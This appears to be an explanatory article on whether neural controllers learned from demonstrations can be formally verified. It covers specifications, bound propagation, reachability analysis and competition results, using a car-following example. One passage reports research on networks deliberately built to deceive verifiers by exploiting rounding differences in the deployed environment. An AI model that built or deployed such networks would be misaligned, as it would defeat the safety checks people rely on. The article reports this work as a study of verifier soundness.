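# Can policies learned by imitating human experts be formally verified?

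## What does it mean to verify a policy learned from human demonstrations?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a robot, car or computer program learns a skill from recordings of people who already have it. Engineers use it when a task is easier to show than to describe. Few drivers could write down a formula for merging onto a motorway, but a camera can record any of them doing it. Formal verification, which comes from hardware and software engineering, means proving mathematically that every possible behaviour of a system meets a stated requirement. The two are hard to combine because a proof has to cover everything that could happen, while recordings only show what certain people did on certain days.

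### A car that follows another car

A simple example is a car following another along one lane of a motorway. Three numbers describe the situation at any moment: the gap $g$ between the two cars, the follower's speed $v$ and the leader's speed $w$. Ten times a second, a computer in the follower reads these numbers and sets an acceleration $a$, which is negative when the car brakes. The policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns the three numbers into an acceleration, so $a = \pi(g, v, w)$. It is often a neural network, which is a long formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Real driving policies use camera images and many other inputs, but three inputs are enough to state the problem.

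The policy in the example comes from recordings of people following other cars. Each recording lists situations and the acceleration the person chose in each. These people are the expert. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), an expert can be either a human operator or an existing control program. Neither is guaranteed to perform well.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to get from the recordings to a policy. In the textbook's outline, an engineer collects the demonstrations, chooses a form for the policy, chooses a loss function that measures how far the policy's action lies from the expert's, and adjusts the weights until the loss is as small as possible. With $N$ recorded moments and the squared error as the loss, this amounts to

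$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\pi_\theta(g_i, v_i, w_i) - a_i\big)^2,$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $a_i$ for the acceleration that the human driver chose at moment $i$. If the driver braked at 1.0 m/s² and the policy would have braked at 0.8, that moment adds 0.04 to the sum. Collisions appear nowhere in the formula. An error of 0.2 costs the same on an open road as it does five metres behind a lorry, and the average runs only over moments that somebody recorded.

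Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward from the recordings, meaning a score that the drivers seem to be trying to maximise, such as a mixture of speed, comfort and distance. It then derives a policy that earns a high score. Many different rewards explain the same driving equally well, so every such method needs an extra rule for choosing among them.

Once the policy is driving, its outputs affect its later inputs. If the car brakes a little late, the gap to the car ahead is smaller a second later than it would have been, and the policy makes its next decision from that smaller gap. The policy and the world it acts on form a closed loop. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of robotics around this loop, because a robot's actions change both its surroundings and what it observes next. Scoring a policy against a recording leaves the loop open,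 because the gap and the car ahead follow the recording whatever the policy outputs.

A common algorithmic expert is model predictive control. At each step, the controller uses equations of motion to predict the next few seconds and finds the best sequence of accelerations within set limits, such as a minimum gap. It applies only the first acceleration, then repeats the process from the new situation. This repeated optimisation takes computing time, which is one reason to train a small network to copy the controller.

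### Writing the requirement down

A specification is a precise statement of what the system must always, never or eventually do. The plainest one for the example is that the follower never hits the leader, or in other words that the gap is always above zero. In linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, it reads

$$\Box\,(g > 0).$$

The square means "always", so the condition in brackets must hold now and at every later moment. A diamond means "eventually", so $\Diamond\,(v \geq 25)$ requires the car to reach 25 m/s now or later, with no deadline. A single moment when the condition fails refutes an "always", but no finite recording can refute an "eventually" without a deadline, since the car might still reach that speed after the recording ends. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) also describes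 signal temporal logic, which adds time windows and margins. In this logic, $\Box_{[0,5]}\,(g > 0)$ covers only the next five seconds, and a run in which the gap never falls below three metres satisfies it by a margin of at least three metres.

Avoiding a collision is a low bar, and traffic law sets a higher one. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, translated the German rules for dual carriageways into temporal logic, giving each rule the shape "always, if the premise holds, then the conclusion holds". The German rule on following requires a driver to keep enough distance to "pull up safely even if it suddenly slows down or stops". *SanDRA* (2025), a paper on checking the decisions of automated vehicles, makes the conclusion of that rule a comparison between the gap and a threshold that depends on both speeds:

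$$\Box\,\big(\text{follows} \Rightarrow g > d_{\text{safe}}(v, w)\big).$$

The law does not give a formula for $d_{\text{safe}}$, so an engineer has to choose one. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) uses a definition known as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. It adds the distance the follower covers during its reaction time, while still accelerating, to the follower's braking distance, then subtracts the leader's braking distance. The paper assumes a reaction time of 0.6 seconds, braking at 6 m/s² for the follower and braking at up to 8 m/s² for the leader. With both cars at 100 km/h, these values give about 48 metres, which is deliberately close to the German rule of thumb that a safe distance in metres is half the speedometer reading. If the road is wet and the follower manages only 4 m/s², the same formula gives about 88 metres. Proving that a policy keeps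 the distance an engineer chose therefore does not prove that the engineer chose the right one.

### What a proof delivers

Manganaris and colleagues describe the many methods in their survey in one form. Each method aims to prove that a controller $\pi$, starting from any state in some set $I$ and operating in a given environment, produces only trajectories that satisfy a specification $\varphi$. The environment is a mathematical model made up of equations of motion and limits on what other road users may do.

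*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark close to the running example, from a yearly friendly competition among tools for verifying neural network controllers. The network performs model predictive control. The leader starts between 79 and 100 metres ahead, at 32 to 32.2 m/s, and the follower starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s. The leader then brakes, with a commanded acceleration of −2 m/s². The equations include air drag and a lag between command and response, and the network issues a new command every 0.1 seconds. For five seconds, the gap must stay at or above 10 metres plus the distance the follower covers in 1.4 seconds, a total of 52 metres at 30 m/s.

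A successful proof covers every combination of starting positions and speeds in those ranges. No number of simulated runs could do the same, because there are infinitely many combinations. The proof doesn't cover anything else, including what happens after the fifth second, or what happens if the leader brakes at 8 m/s², there is a patch of ice or a third car cuts in.

Even the network in the proof is an idealisation. Verifiers treat it as a function of exact real numbers, but the car's computer rounds, and the order of its additions can vary with the hardware. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) give an example from one standard number format and rounding mode, where $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ comes out as 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. They built networks whose behaviour changes with such details of the deployment environment, and every verifier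 they tested was vulnerable to this attack. They designed those networks to deceive, so the result is not evidence that an honestly trained car-following network strays far from its idealised version. It does mean that a proof about the idealised network may not hold for the one running in the car, even if the proof models the road accurately.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. Either is easy to achieve alone. A program that returns "unknown" to every question is sound. A program that simulates a thousand runs and reports "true" if none ends in a crash is complete, as Szász and colleagues point out for search methods of this kind, because a safe policy has no crashes to find. Soundness is essential for safety, because a "true" from an unsound verifier like this one is not a proof.

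A sound verifier returns "verified" if it finds a proof, "falsified" if it finds a concrete run that breaks the specification, and "unknown" if it finds neither. A falsifying run might be a particular starting gap and pair of speeds from which the follower ends up too close. CORA, one of the tools in the competition, searches for such runs by random simulation and then recomputes any it finds with rigorous bounds, because simulation alone is not sound.

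"Unknown" means that the tool has proved the system neither safe nor unsafe, so the result doesn't count for or against the policy. It is common mainly because sound tools usually compute an over-approximation, a set that contains every state the closed loop can reach and possibly some that it never enters. If that set overlaps the forbidden region, the overlap may include states the system can actually reach, or it may come only from the approximation. Sasaki and colleagues report an example with a controller that docks one spacecraft with another. The simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's computed set grew explosively over time, and the result was "unknown".

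### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Calling a learned car-following policy good may mean that it meets a requirement written independently of the recordings, that it drives like the people it learned from, or that it passed its tests. A policy can meet any one of these standards and fail another.

Suppose the recorded drivers keep 25 metres at 100 km/h. A policy that imitates them perfectly has zero loss, but it continuously breaks the 48-metre rule because it also keeps 25 metres. This example is plausible. *Quantification of Actual Road User Behavior* (2022) compared traffic recordings published by the robotaxi company Waymo with the safe-distance rule and the speed limit, and found significantly more deviation from the safe-distance rule.

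Conversely, a policy can satisfy its specification without resembling any driver in the data. If a car never moves, its gap to the leader always stays above zero unless the leader reverses into it, so a verifier would correctly certify the policy under that assumption. A requirement that the car eventually reach a certain speed would rule this policy out, but whoever writes the specification has to think of including it.

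The claim that a policy drives like a human is also too vague to prove or refute until someone specifies how to measure it. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) built simulated drivers from recordings of German motorway traffic, as well as simulated people handing an object to a robot, and scored both with standard measures of realism. The scores and rankings changed substantially depending on how the researchers represented the movements, and realism did not consistently predict which models were useful for training a robot.

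A policy can match the recordings closely and still fail its first real test. *LaWanle* (2026), a paper on why driving models fail at simple turns, notes that a model can score well on nuScenes, a public driving dataset, by merely extrapolating its own motion. On another benchmark, nuPlan, open-loop and closed-loop scores rank planners differently. In the running example, suppose the recorded drivers hold a steady speed 99 per cent of the time and brake at 3 m/s² in the remaining 1 per cent. A policy that ignores the leader and always outputs zero acceleration has a mean squared error of just 0.09, but on the road it hits the leader the first time the leader stops. Less crude policies can also fail in closed loop, because small errors carry the car into situations that the drivers never recorded.

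A policy can also pass every test and still violate the requirement. The car might handle ten thousand simulated braking manoeuvres and yet accelerate when the gap is between 31.2 and 31.3 metres and the leader is doing just under 20 m/s. Random trials can easily miss a range that small. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) includes a benchmark for this problem, made up of small networks with planted violations that standard search methods struggle to find. Every instance contains a violation, so a tool that reports a proof that there is none probably has a bug.

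Evidence from road miles has the same weakness, and a second one. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in, which suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles. That inference no longer holds if other drivers change their behaviour, for instance by driving more aggressively around automated cars once they are used to them. Even if they don't, the inference is not very strong, because if failures occur at random, a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without one.

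Tests can also expose a false assumption in a proof. Suppose a proof that a following car will never hit its leader assumes that the leader never brakes harder than 2 m/s². If a driver on the test track brakes at 8 m/s² and the follower hits the leader, the proof is still mathematically valid, but the test has shown that drivers can brake harder than the assumption allows.

### What a proof needs, and what demonstrations supply

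A proof about the following car needs the policy, a model of the world, a specification and a set of starting states. Dalrymple and colleagues, who propose building AI systems around guarantees of this kind, say the model should cover every future effect that bears on safety and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little.

Training on demonstrations determines the policy's weights, but the proof does not use the demonstrations themselves. The ARCH-COMP benchmarks include networks that copy another controller and networks trained by trial and error, and the same tools analyse both from the weights alone.

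Recordings help only partly with the model of the world. They show how leaders braked on the recorded days, and an engineer can fit a range to that. But the hardest braking in the data may not be the hardest a car can do, and the recorded traffic was reacting to a human follower. Engineers have to measure how quickly the follower's own brakes respond on a wet road on a test track.

Recordings also suggest where to start, but they contain a finite list of situations and the proof needs a region, so someone has to choose its boundary. A tight boundary around the data limits the proof to familiar traffic, while a wider one includes situations that no demonstration covers. Those are the situations where the policy is most likely to fail, and the ones a safety engineer would most want the proof to cover.

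Demonstrations help least with the specification. They record what people did without marking which actions were wrong. A 25-metre gap between cars in the data might reflect a habit, a lapse or a traffic jam. An engineer can try to infer the rule from the behaviour, but a rule inferred from drivers who tailgate may permit tailgating. Proving that the policy meets such a rule would then amount to proving that it drives like its expert.

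The starting point for verification therefore depends on the expert. To build a model predictive controller, an engineer must write down equations of motion and a list of limits, so anyone who later wants to verify a network that copies the controller already has a draft of the world model and the specification, which a human driver would not provide.

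## How is a neural network controller proved safe?

Even with the policy, the world model, the specification and the starting states defined, proving the following car safe is difficult because the policy is a long formula and every acceleration it outputs changes its inputs a tenth of a second later. Most tools check a single pass through a single network, and the methods for checking this closed loop build on those tools.

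### Bounding the output of one network

Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, state the problem for a single network $f$ with two conditions. A precondition $P$ describes the inputs of interest, a postcondition $Q$ describes the acceptable outputs, and the verifier has to decide whether

$$\forall x:\; P(x) \Rightarrow Q(f(x)).$$

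One example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions and the oldest benchmark in the field. Its networks use five measurements, such as the distance and angle to another aircraft, to select one of five pieces of advice. One requirement is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching.

There are infinitely many such situations, so a verifier pushes a whole range of inputs through the network at once. The following network is small enough to do this by hand. Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ can each be anything from 0 to 1, and

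$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

ReLU, the most common building block in these networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero.

Interval bound propagation computes a lowest and a highest value at each stage. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ lies between −1 and 1, so $h_1$ lies between 0 and 1. So does $h_2$, and $y$ therefore lies between 0 and 2. But $y$ equals the distance between $x_1$ and $x_2$, which never exceeds 1, so the interval from 0 to 2 is an over-approximation. It is tight enough to prove that $y$ stays below 3, but if the specification is $y \leq 1.5$, the verifier must return "unknown" even though the requirement holds.

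The excess arises because $h_1$ reaches 1 only when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, while $h_2$ reaches 1 only in the opposite corner. Bounding each neuron with its own interval ignores the fact that both depend on the same inputs. Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026), in *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, show how much this dependency problem can matter. They write one quantity in two algebraically equal ways and need to prove that it is never positive. For the same variable ranges, interval arithmetic puts the first version between −5.75 and 1.5 and the second between −5 and 0, so only the second gives a proof.

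### Straight lines and case splits

A method called CROWN bounds each neuron with straight lines instead of two fixed numbers. When $z$ lies between −1 and 1, ReLU$(z)$ never rises above the line $(z+1)/2$, which joins the two ends of its graph. In the small network, this gives

$$y \;\leq\; \frac{(x_1 - x_2) + 1}{2} + \frac{(x_2 - x_1) + 1}{2} \;=\; 1.$$

The inputs cancel and the bound is exact, because the lines keep track of how each neuron depends on $x_1$ and $x_2$.

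Linear bounds can also be too loose to prove a true specification. Suppose the specification is $y \leq x_1 + x_2$, which is true because neither input is negative. The linear bound shows only that $y - x_1 - x_2 \leq 1 - x_1 - x_2$. The right-hand side is 1 at $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, but the proof needs it to be at most 0.

Branch and bound closes such gaps by splitting the problem into cases. If $x_1 \geq x_2$, then $h_2$ is zero and $y = x_1 - x_2$, so $y \leq 1$. Also, $y - x_1 - x_2 = -2x_2$, which is never positive. The case $x_2 \geq x_1$ is symmetric, so both requirements hold for all inputs. After the split, plain intervals are enough to prove $y \leq 1$, because one neuron is zero and the other is at most 1.

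In a larger network, a neuron needs a split only if its input can be either positive or negative. With $k$ such neurons there may be $2^k$ cases, so a tool computes bounds first and splits only where they can't settle whether the property holds. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, does this on graphics processors. The α stands for the slopes of the lower lines, which the verifier tunes to tighten the bound, and the β for extra terms it adds to account for the conditions of each split.

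The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but has more neurons of uncertain sign, which makes the same property harder to prove.

### Hard in the worst case

Finding an input that makes a ReLU network violate a linear requirement is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check, but an algorithm that could always find one quickly would also solve thousands of other problems quickly, including scheduling and circuit design problems for which researchers have found no fast general method in decades of work.

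A benchmark called SAT ReLU makes the connection concrete. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how it turns a logic puzzle into a network with one hidden layer. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one way to encode this clause is the neuron

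$$\text{ReLU}\big(1 - x_A - x_B - (1 - x_C)\big),$$

which outputs 0 if the clause holds and 1 if it fails. Two more neurons per letter can form $\text{ReLU}(x) - \text{ReLU}(2x - 1)$, which is zero at 0 and at 1 and positive in between, so the specification can exclude fractional answers. An input that makes all these terms zero solves the puzzle. A verifier that quickly settled every network of this kind would quickly settle every such puzzle.

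The theorem concerns the worst case as networks grow, so particular networks may still be easy to verify. In the puzzles, the number of inputs grows with the number of letters, whereas the following car has three inputs however many neurons its policy has. A single hidden layer of 100 ReLU neurons divides a three-dimensional input space into at most 166,751 pieces, rather than $2^{100}$. The network is linear on each piece, so a standard optimisation routine can check each one. Deeper networks can have many more pieces.

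The theorem also doesn't rule out sound methods that sometimes return "unknown", such as bound propagation without splits, which run fast on networks of any shape. Engineers can make verification easier by training a network to have tight bounds, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. One of the competition's benchmarks comes from six image classifiers trained to be provably robust. With 1,000 seconds per question, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, and on 14 per cent of the questions about the worst network.

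### What the tools can settle

The VNN-COMP competition has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Eight teams entered in 2025 and one withdrew. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, the main track had 16 benchmarks and an extended track had 9, and α,β-CROWN won by settling 2,575 main-track questions, 1,493 with proofs and 1,082 with counterexamples.

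The 2026 edition had 13 tools, 24 main benchmarks and 3,373 questions in the main track. α,β-CROWN won again and settled 3,164 of the questions, or 94 per cent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network in both years was an image classifier with 138 million parameters.

The 94 per cent is a poor measure of how well the winner handles large networks. Nearly a third of the questions concern small sentence classifiers with 30 inputs and about 4,000 parameters. The 138-million-parameter network accounts for only 18 questions, so settling all or none of them would barely change the overall rate. A deliberately basic entry called SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation without splitting, found 1,007 counterexamples but only 544 proofs. It ran without a graphics processor, so the comparison is imperfect, but the result suggests that much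 of the effort in a modern verifier goes into proving that the last few doubtful cases are safe.

A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Even so, Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool and one from the winner. They recorded none from Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 questions settled. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Hardly anyone will read all the code of such a tool, so it would help if verifiers produced proofs that a small, separate program could check. The organisers want to require this eventually.

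There is also a gap between the original network and the one the verifier checks. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that the tools check a copy translated into a standard file format called ONNX. ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute, and its documentation describes convolution, the basic operation of image networks, in a single sentence.

### Closing the loop

Reachability analysis extends these bounds from a single decision to a whole drive. For the following car, the tool starts with a set containing every possible gap and pair of speeds. It bounds the accelerations that the network can output over that set, then uses the equations of motion to compute a new set containing every state the cars could reach 0.1 seconds later. It must also enclose the states in between, since a collision could happen between two commands. If none of these sets touches the forbidden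 region, the tool repeats the calculation from the new set, taking 50 rounds to cover five seconds of driving.

Each round starts from the previous round's over-approximation, so the excess compounds. For example, a simple policy might steer the speed towards 30 m/s by setting $a = -(v - 30)$. After 0.1 seconds, the new speed is $v + 0.1a$, which is 10 per cent closer to 30. If the speed starts between 29.9 and 30.1 m/s, the true range shrinks from 0.2 m/s to about 0.001 m/s in 50 steps.

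Interval arithmetic gives the opposite result. It puts $v$ between 29.9 and 30.1 and $a$ between −0.1 and 0.1, then adds the extremes as if a fast car might also be accelerating. The new range for $v$ is 29.89 to 30.11, which is 10 per cent wider. After 50 steps, the range has grown by a factor of $1.1^{50}$, or about 117, and spans more than 23 m/s. The policy is stable and the analysis is sound, but a range this wide is useless. If the range had grown by 1 per cent a step, it would be only 1.6 times as wide after 50 steps.

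Zonotopes solve the problem in this example by describing every quantity in terms of shared unknowns. The speed is written as $v = 30 + 0.1\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is between −1 and 1. The acceleration is $-0.1\varepsilon$, with the same $\varepsilon$, so the next speed is $30 + 0.09\varepsilon$. The range shrinks by 10 per cent, as it should. However, a ReLU neuron whose input could be positive or negative introduces a new unknown, and the tool eventually has to merge some of the unknowns, which makes the computed range somewhat too wide again. Star sets add linear constraints on the unknowns, so a tool can split a set exactly where a neuron switches and follow each part separately. This is more precise, but the number of parts can multiply.

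Taylor models can handle nonlinear equations, such as air drag that grows with the square of the speed. The square of $30 + 0.1\varepsilon$ is $900 + 6\varepsilon + 0.01\varepsilon^2$. A zonotope can represent only linear terms exactly, so it has to enclose the last term in an interval. A Taylor model keeps that term as part of a polynomial in the starting state and adds a small interval for whatever the polynomial leaves out. Harapanahalli and colleagues describe these representations as tighter but say they require more computation.

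Another remedy is to simplify the set less often. A multi-step bound treats, say, ten control cycles as one long formula and draws a new box only at the end. If each new box adds 10 per cent to the width, drawing five boxes over 50 steps multiplies the width by about 1.6, compared with 117 for a box at every step. The drawback is that the formula contains ten copies of the network, so ten times as many neurons may need splitting. The version of the competition's specification language introduced in 2026 can express properties that involve several applications of one network.

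Cameras make verification more difficult, because no simple equation gives the image a car will see from a particular position. One benchmark takes a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images and joins it to a second network that generates the images. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's sideways position, its heading error and two numbers that represent variations in the surroundings. The verifier checks that the steering stays within a narrow band around a set of linear formulas, and reachability analysis can then use the band in place of the network. A verifier can't check the proof's assumption that the generated images include everything a real camera could show.

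### Safety without a time limit

All of these calculations stop at a chosen time. A certificate function can remove the time limit. For safety, the usual kind is a barrier function $B$, which assigns a number to every state. Let $F(x)$ be the state that follows $x$ after the policy acts for one cycle. The function has to satisfy three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned} &B(x) \leq 0 \text{ for every starting state } x,\\ &B(x) > 0 \text{ for every forbidden state } x,\\ &\text{if } B(x) \leq 0, \text{ then } B(F(x)) \leq 0. \end{aligned}$$

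The system starts where $B$ is at most zero, and by the third condition it stays there after every step. $B$ is positive in every forbidden state, so the system never enters one. If other drivers can influence the next state, the third condition must hold for everything they might do. A physical system also moves between commands, so a complete proof must either cover those moments separately or use a continuous version of the condition, in which $B$ must be falling wherever it equals zero.

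Each condition involves at most one step, so excess cannot accumulate over 50 rounds. The difficulty is finding a suitable $B$. If one candidate fails, the policy may still be safe and another candidate may work. Researchers often train a second network to serve as $B$ and verify it together with the policy. A related certificate, the Lyapunov function, proves that a system reaches its target, for example that a drone settles into a hover. Its value keeps falling, like stored energy draining away, until the system gets there.

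### A proof for a highway controller

For cars, physics can guide the choice of certificate. Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) used such a certificate in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* to prove that a car on a highway never collides, however long the trip. KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with computer decisions. A person supplies the key ideas of the proof, and the program checks every logical step.

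The proof assumes two cars on one straight lane. Neither reverses or exceeds a fixed top speed, and both accelerate and brake within fixed limits. The controlled car makes a new decision at least once every $T$ seconds, not necessarily at regular intervals, and can always brake with at least some minimum force. The other car may do anything within its limits at any moment. The proof also excludes starting states in which a crash is already unavoidable.

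When the controlled car is behind, the central idea is that the cars must still be apart after both have braked to a stop. If $b$ is the braking the follower can rely on and $c$ is the hardest the leader can brake, the gap has to satisfy

$$g > \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{w^2}{2c}.$$

With both cars at 30 m/s, $b = 5$ m/s² and $c = 8$ m/s², this comes to about 34 metres. Before choosing an acceleration $a$, the follower also has to allow for what happens until its next decision. In time $T$ it covers $vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2$ and its speed changes to $v + aT$, which changes its stopping distance as well. Together, these effects add

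$$\left(\frac{a}{b} + 1\right)\left(vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2\right)$$

to the required gap. With $T = 0.1$ seconds, holding a steady speed takes 3 more metres and accelerating at 2 m/s² takes 4.2. (If the car would come to a stop before its next decision, a simpler formula applies.) The controller may choose any acceleration that passes this test. If its choice fails, it has to brake.

Prebet and colleagues proved that every controller obeying this rule avoids collisions, for any values of the limits. They also proved the case in which the other car is behind. KeYmaera X takes less than 20 seconds to check either theorem. Neither theorem involves a network, so a separate step is needed to show that a particular network follows the rule. A verifier checks whether the network's choice passes the test in every state that satisfies the stopping condition. This check involves only one pass through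 the network, but most verifiers can't handle the squared speeds, so the researchers used NCubeV, which can handle polynomials.

The researchers checked two networks, and both failed. They had trained them in a highway simulator by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a reward), not by imitation. For the first network, NCubeV took 3.6 hours and found 14,917 regions of inputs where the network made unsafe choices. Simulations started from these regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic. In 1,000 separate runs in which the car in front made an emergency stop, the network crashed 996 times, although braking in time would have prevented every crash. There were no crashes when a run-time guard replaced each action that failed the safety test.

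The main reason was that simulated drivers rarely braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond. The researchers trained a second, smaller network with frequent emergency stops, and it got through 1,000 test runs without a crash. NCubeV still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic. The same check would work on a network that copies human drivers. Recordings of ordinary traffic also contain few emergency stops, so a network trained on them could easily have the same weakness.

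The proof also exposed problems in the simulator. The networks supplied with the simulator had a "brake" action that could make the car speed up, because it only lowered the target speed, which could still be above the car's current speed. In some simulations, the car crashed even while braking as hard as it could, although the theorem rules this out. Those crashes disappeared when the researchers made the simulator compute motion in finer time steps.

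### How large a system can the tools handle?

The sizes below are those researchers attempt in current benchmarks and experiments. A tool may not settle every question in a given row.

| Question | Network | Inputs or states | Cases covered | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an image keep its label? | 138 million parameters | 150,528 | Small changes to one image | Ladner and colleagues |
| Is the ACAS Xu advice acceptable? | About 13,000 parameters | 5 | Wide ranges of each measurement | Ladner and colleagues |
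| Does a learned safety certificate hold? | 1,000 to 4,000 parameters | 2 to 6 | A whole bounded state space | Ladner and colleagues |
| Does a simulated drone settle? | 275 parameters | 6 | Ring-shaped regions around the target | Ladner and colleagues |
| Does a highway controller avoid collisions? | Two layers of 16 neurons | Positions and speeds of up to five cars | Every state from which braking still works | Prebet and colleagues |
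| Do a drone's flight paths converge? | Controller and certificate trained together | 10 | One region of the state space | Harapanahalli and colleagues |

The gap between the first row and the others is partly due to how much each proof has to cover. Proofs about large image networks cover only tiny changes to a single picture. In one benchmark for indoor robots, for example, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre. A certificate, by contrast, has to hold for every state the system might enter, and in the competition's versions the verifier has to analyse the policy, the equations of motion and the certificate as one combined network. Architecture also matters. One of the competition's benchmarks tests whether two vision transformers, which are small networks related to those in today's largest models, keep their labels when an image changes slightly. They have two or three layers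 and at most 76,000 parameters because their designers shrank them to make verification easier.

The closed-loop figures don't establish a single limit because they come from different verification problems. The 275-parameter drone benchmark approximates the laws of motion with a small network, so a proof there applies to that approximation. NCubeV took 1.9 hours on the network with two layers of 16 neurons, but it was listing every unsafe region, which often takes longer than finding one or proving that there are none.

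The ten-state drone took less than ten minutes to train and certify. The proof shows that flight paths starting close together converge as long as they stay within the certified region, but it doesn't show that the drone avoids obstacles. The speed comes from a mathematical shortcut that reduces the number of matrices to check from $2^{100}$ to $2^{10}$, or 1,024. The number still doubles with every additional state, so 20 states would need about a million checks and 40 about a trillion.

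## Which imitation-trained neural controllers have been verified?

Many of the small networks in the yearly competition on closed-loop verification learned by copying another controller. Sasaki and colleagues' report on the 2026 edition covers four tools and twelve benchmarks. Seven of the benchmarks include a network that learned from an existing controller or stands in for one. Two others use reinforcement learning, and the descriptions of the remaining three omit how the network learned. No human demonstrator appears in any of the twelve.

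### The expert behind "behaviour cloning"

Four of the networks are labelled "behaviour cloning". One controls a single pendulum, two control a double pendulum and one flies a simulated aircraft. The 2026 descriptions do not specify the expert, but *ARCH-COMP20 Category Report* (Johnson, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2020) explains that the demonstrations came from two standard methods of optimal control rather than from people.

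The simpler method, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), applies to systems with linear equations of motion. It minimises the sum over time of squared deviations from the target and squared control effort. The expert's action is $u = -Kx$, where $x$ is the state and $K$ is a fixed matrix. Pendulums aren't linear, so an iterative version (iLQR) simplifies the equations around one trajectory, solves the simplified problem and repeats the process around the improved trajectory. The benchmark's designers ran these programs from many starting states and defined expert actions as those that brought the system to its goal in finite time.

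Two more networks copy model predictive controllers. One drives a unicycle, a simplified car described by its position, heading and speed, and the other steadies a sprung cart by rotating a weight. Another network copies a known nonlinear controller that turns a rigid body in space. The cruise controller's network is described as computing the optimal actions of model predictive control, but its training data is not specified.

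A dash in the table means the tool reported no result. The verdicts come from Sasaki and colleagues. The pendulum and aircraft experts and the size of the cart network come from Johnson and colleagues.

| Controller | Expert | Hidden layers | Starting set | Duration | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Model predictive control | 5 × 20 neurons | Gap 79–100 m, each speed within a 0.2 m/s range | 5 s | Verified | Verified | Verified | Verified |
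| Cart with rotating weight | Model predictive control | 3 × 100 | Range of 0.1 in each of 4 states | 20 s | Verified | Verified | Verified | – |
| Unicycle | Model predictive control | 1 × 500 | Range of 0.05 in each position, 0.01 in heading and speed | 10 s | Verified | Verified | Verified | – |
| Single pendulum | LQR and iLQR | Not given | Angle 1.0–1.175, angular speed 0–0.2 | 1 s | Verified | Verified | Verified | Falsified |
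| Double pendulum, "less robust" | LQR and iLQR | Not given | 1.0–1.3 in each of 4 states | 1 s | Unknown | Verified | Verified | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" | LQR and iLQR | Not given | 1.0–1.3 in each of 4 states | 0.4 s | Falsified | Falsified | Falsified | – |
| Aircraft | LQR and iLQR | Not given | 0–1 in 6 of 12 states, the rest 0 | 2 s | Falsified | Falsified | Falsified | – |
| Attitude control | A known nonlinear controller | 3 × 64 | Range of 0.01 in each of 6 states | 3 s | Verified | Verified | Verified | Unclear |

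The last entry is unclear because immrax's result appears as falsified in the results table and as verified in the text.

### What the verdicts cover

At least one tool proved the requirement for six of the eight networks, and three tools found concrete violations for the other two. The proofs have also become much faster. In 2020, the tool NNV ran out of memory on the unicycle, but three tools now verify it in 7 to 11 seconds each.

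Most of the proofs cover only a very small region of starting states. The unicycle, for example, starts somewhere in a square five centimetres wide (if its distances are in metres) and has ten seconds to reach its target. Simulated runs reach the target only at the last moment, so JuliaReach had to split even this region into 21 boxes to make its bounds tight enough for the proof.

The single pendulum shows how much the choice of starting region can matter. It starts tilted and has to be within 1 radian of upright from half a second onwards. In 2020, the starting angle could be up to 1.2 radians. The tool OVERT, using a discrete-time version of the equations, found a start from which the pendulum was still outside the limit at half a second. The 2026 starting set stops at 1.175 radians, about 1.4 degrees lower, and three tools prove that the pendulum meets the requirement.

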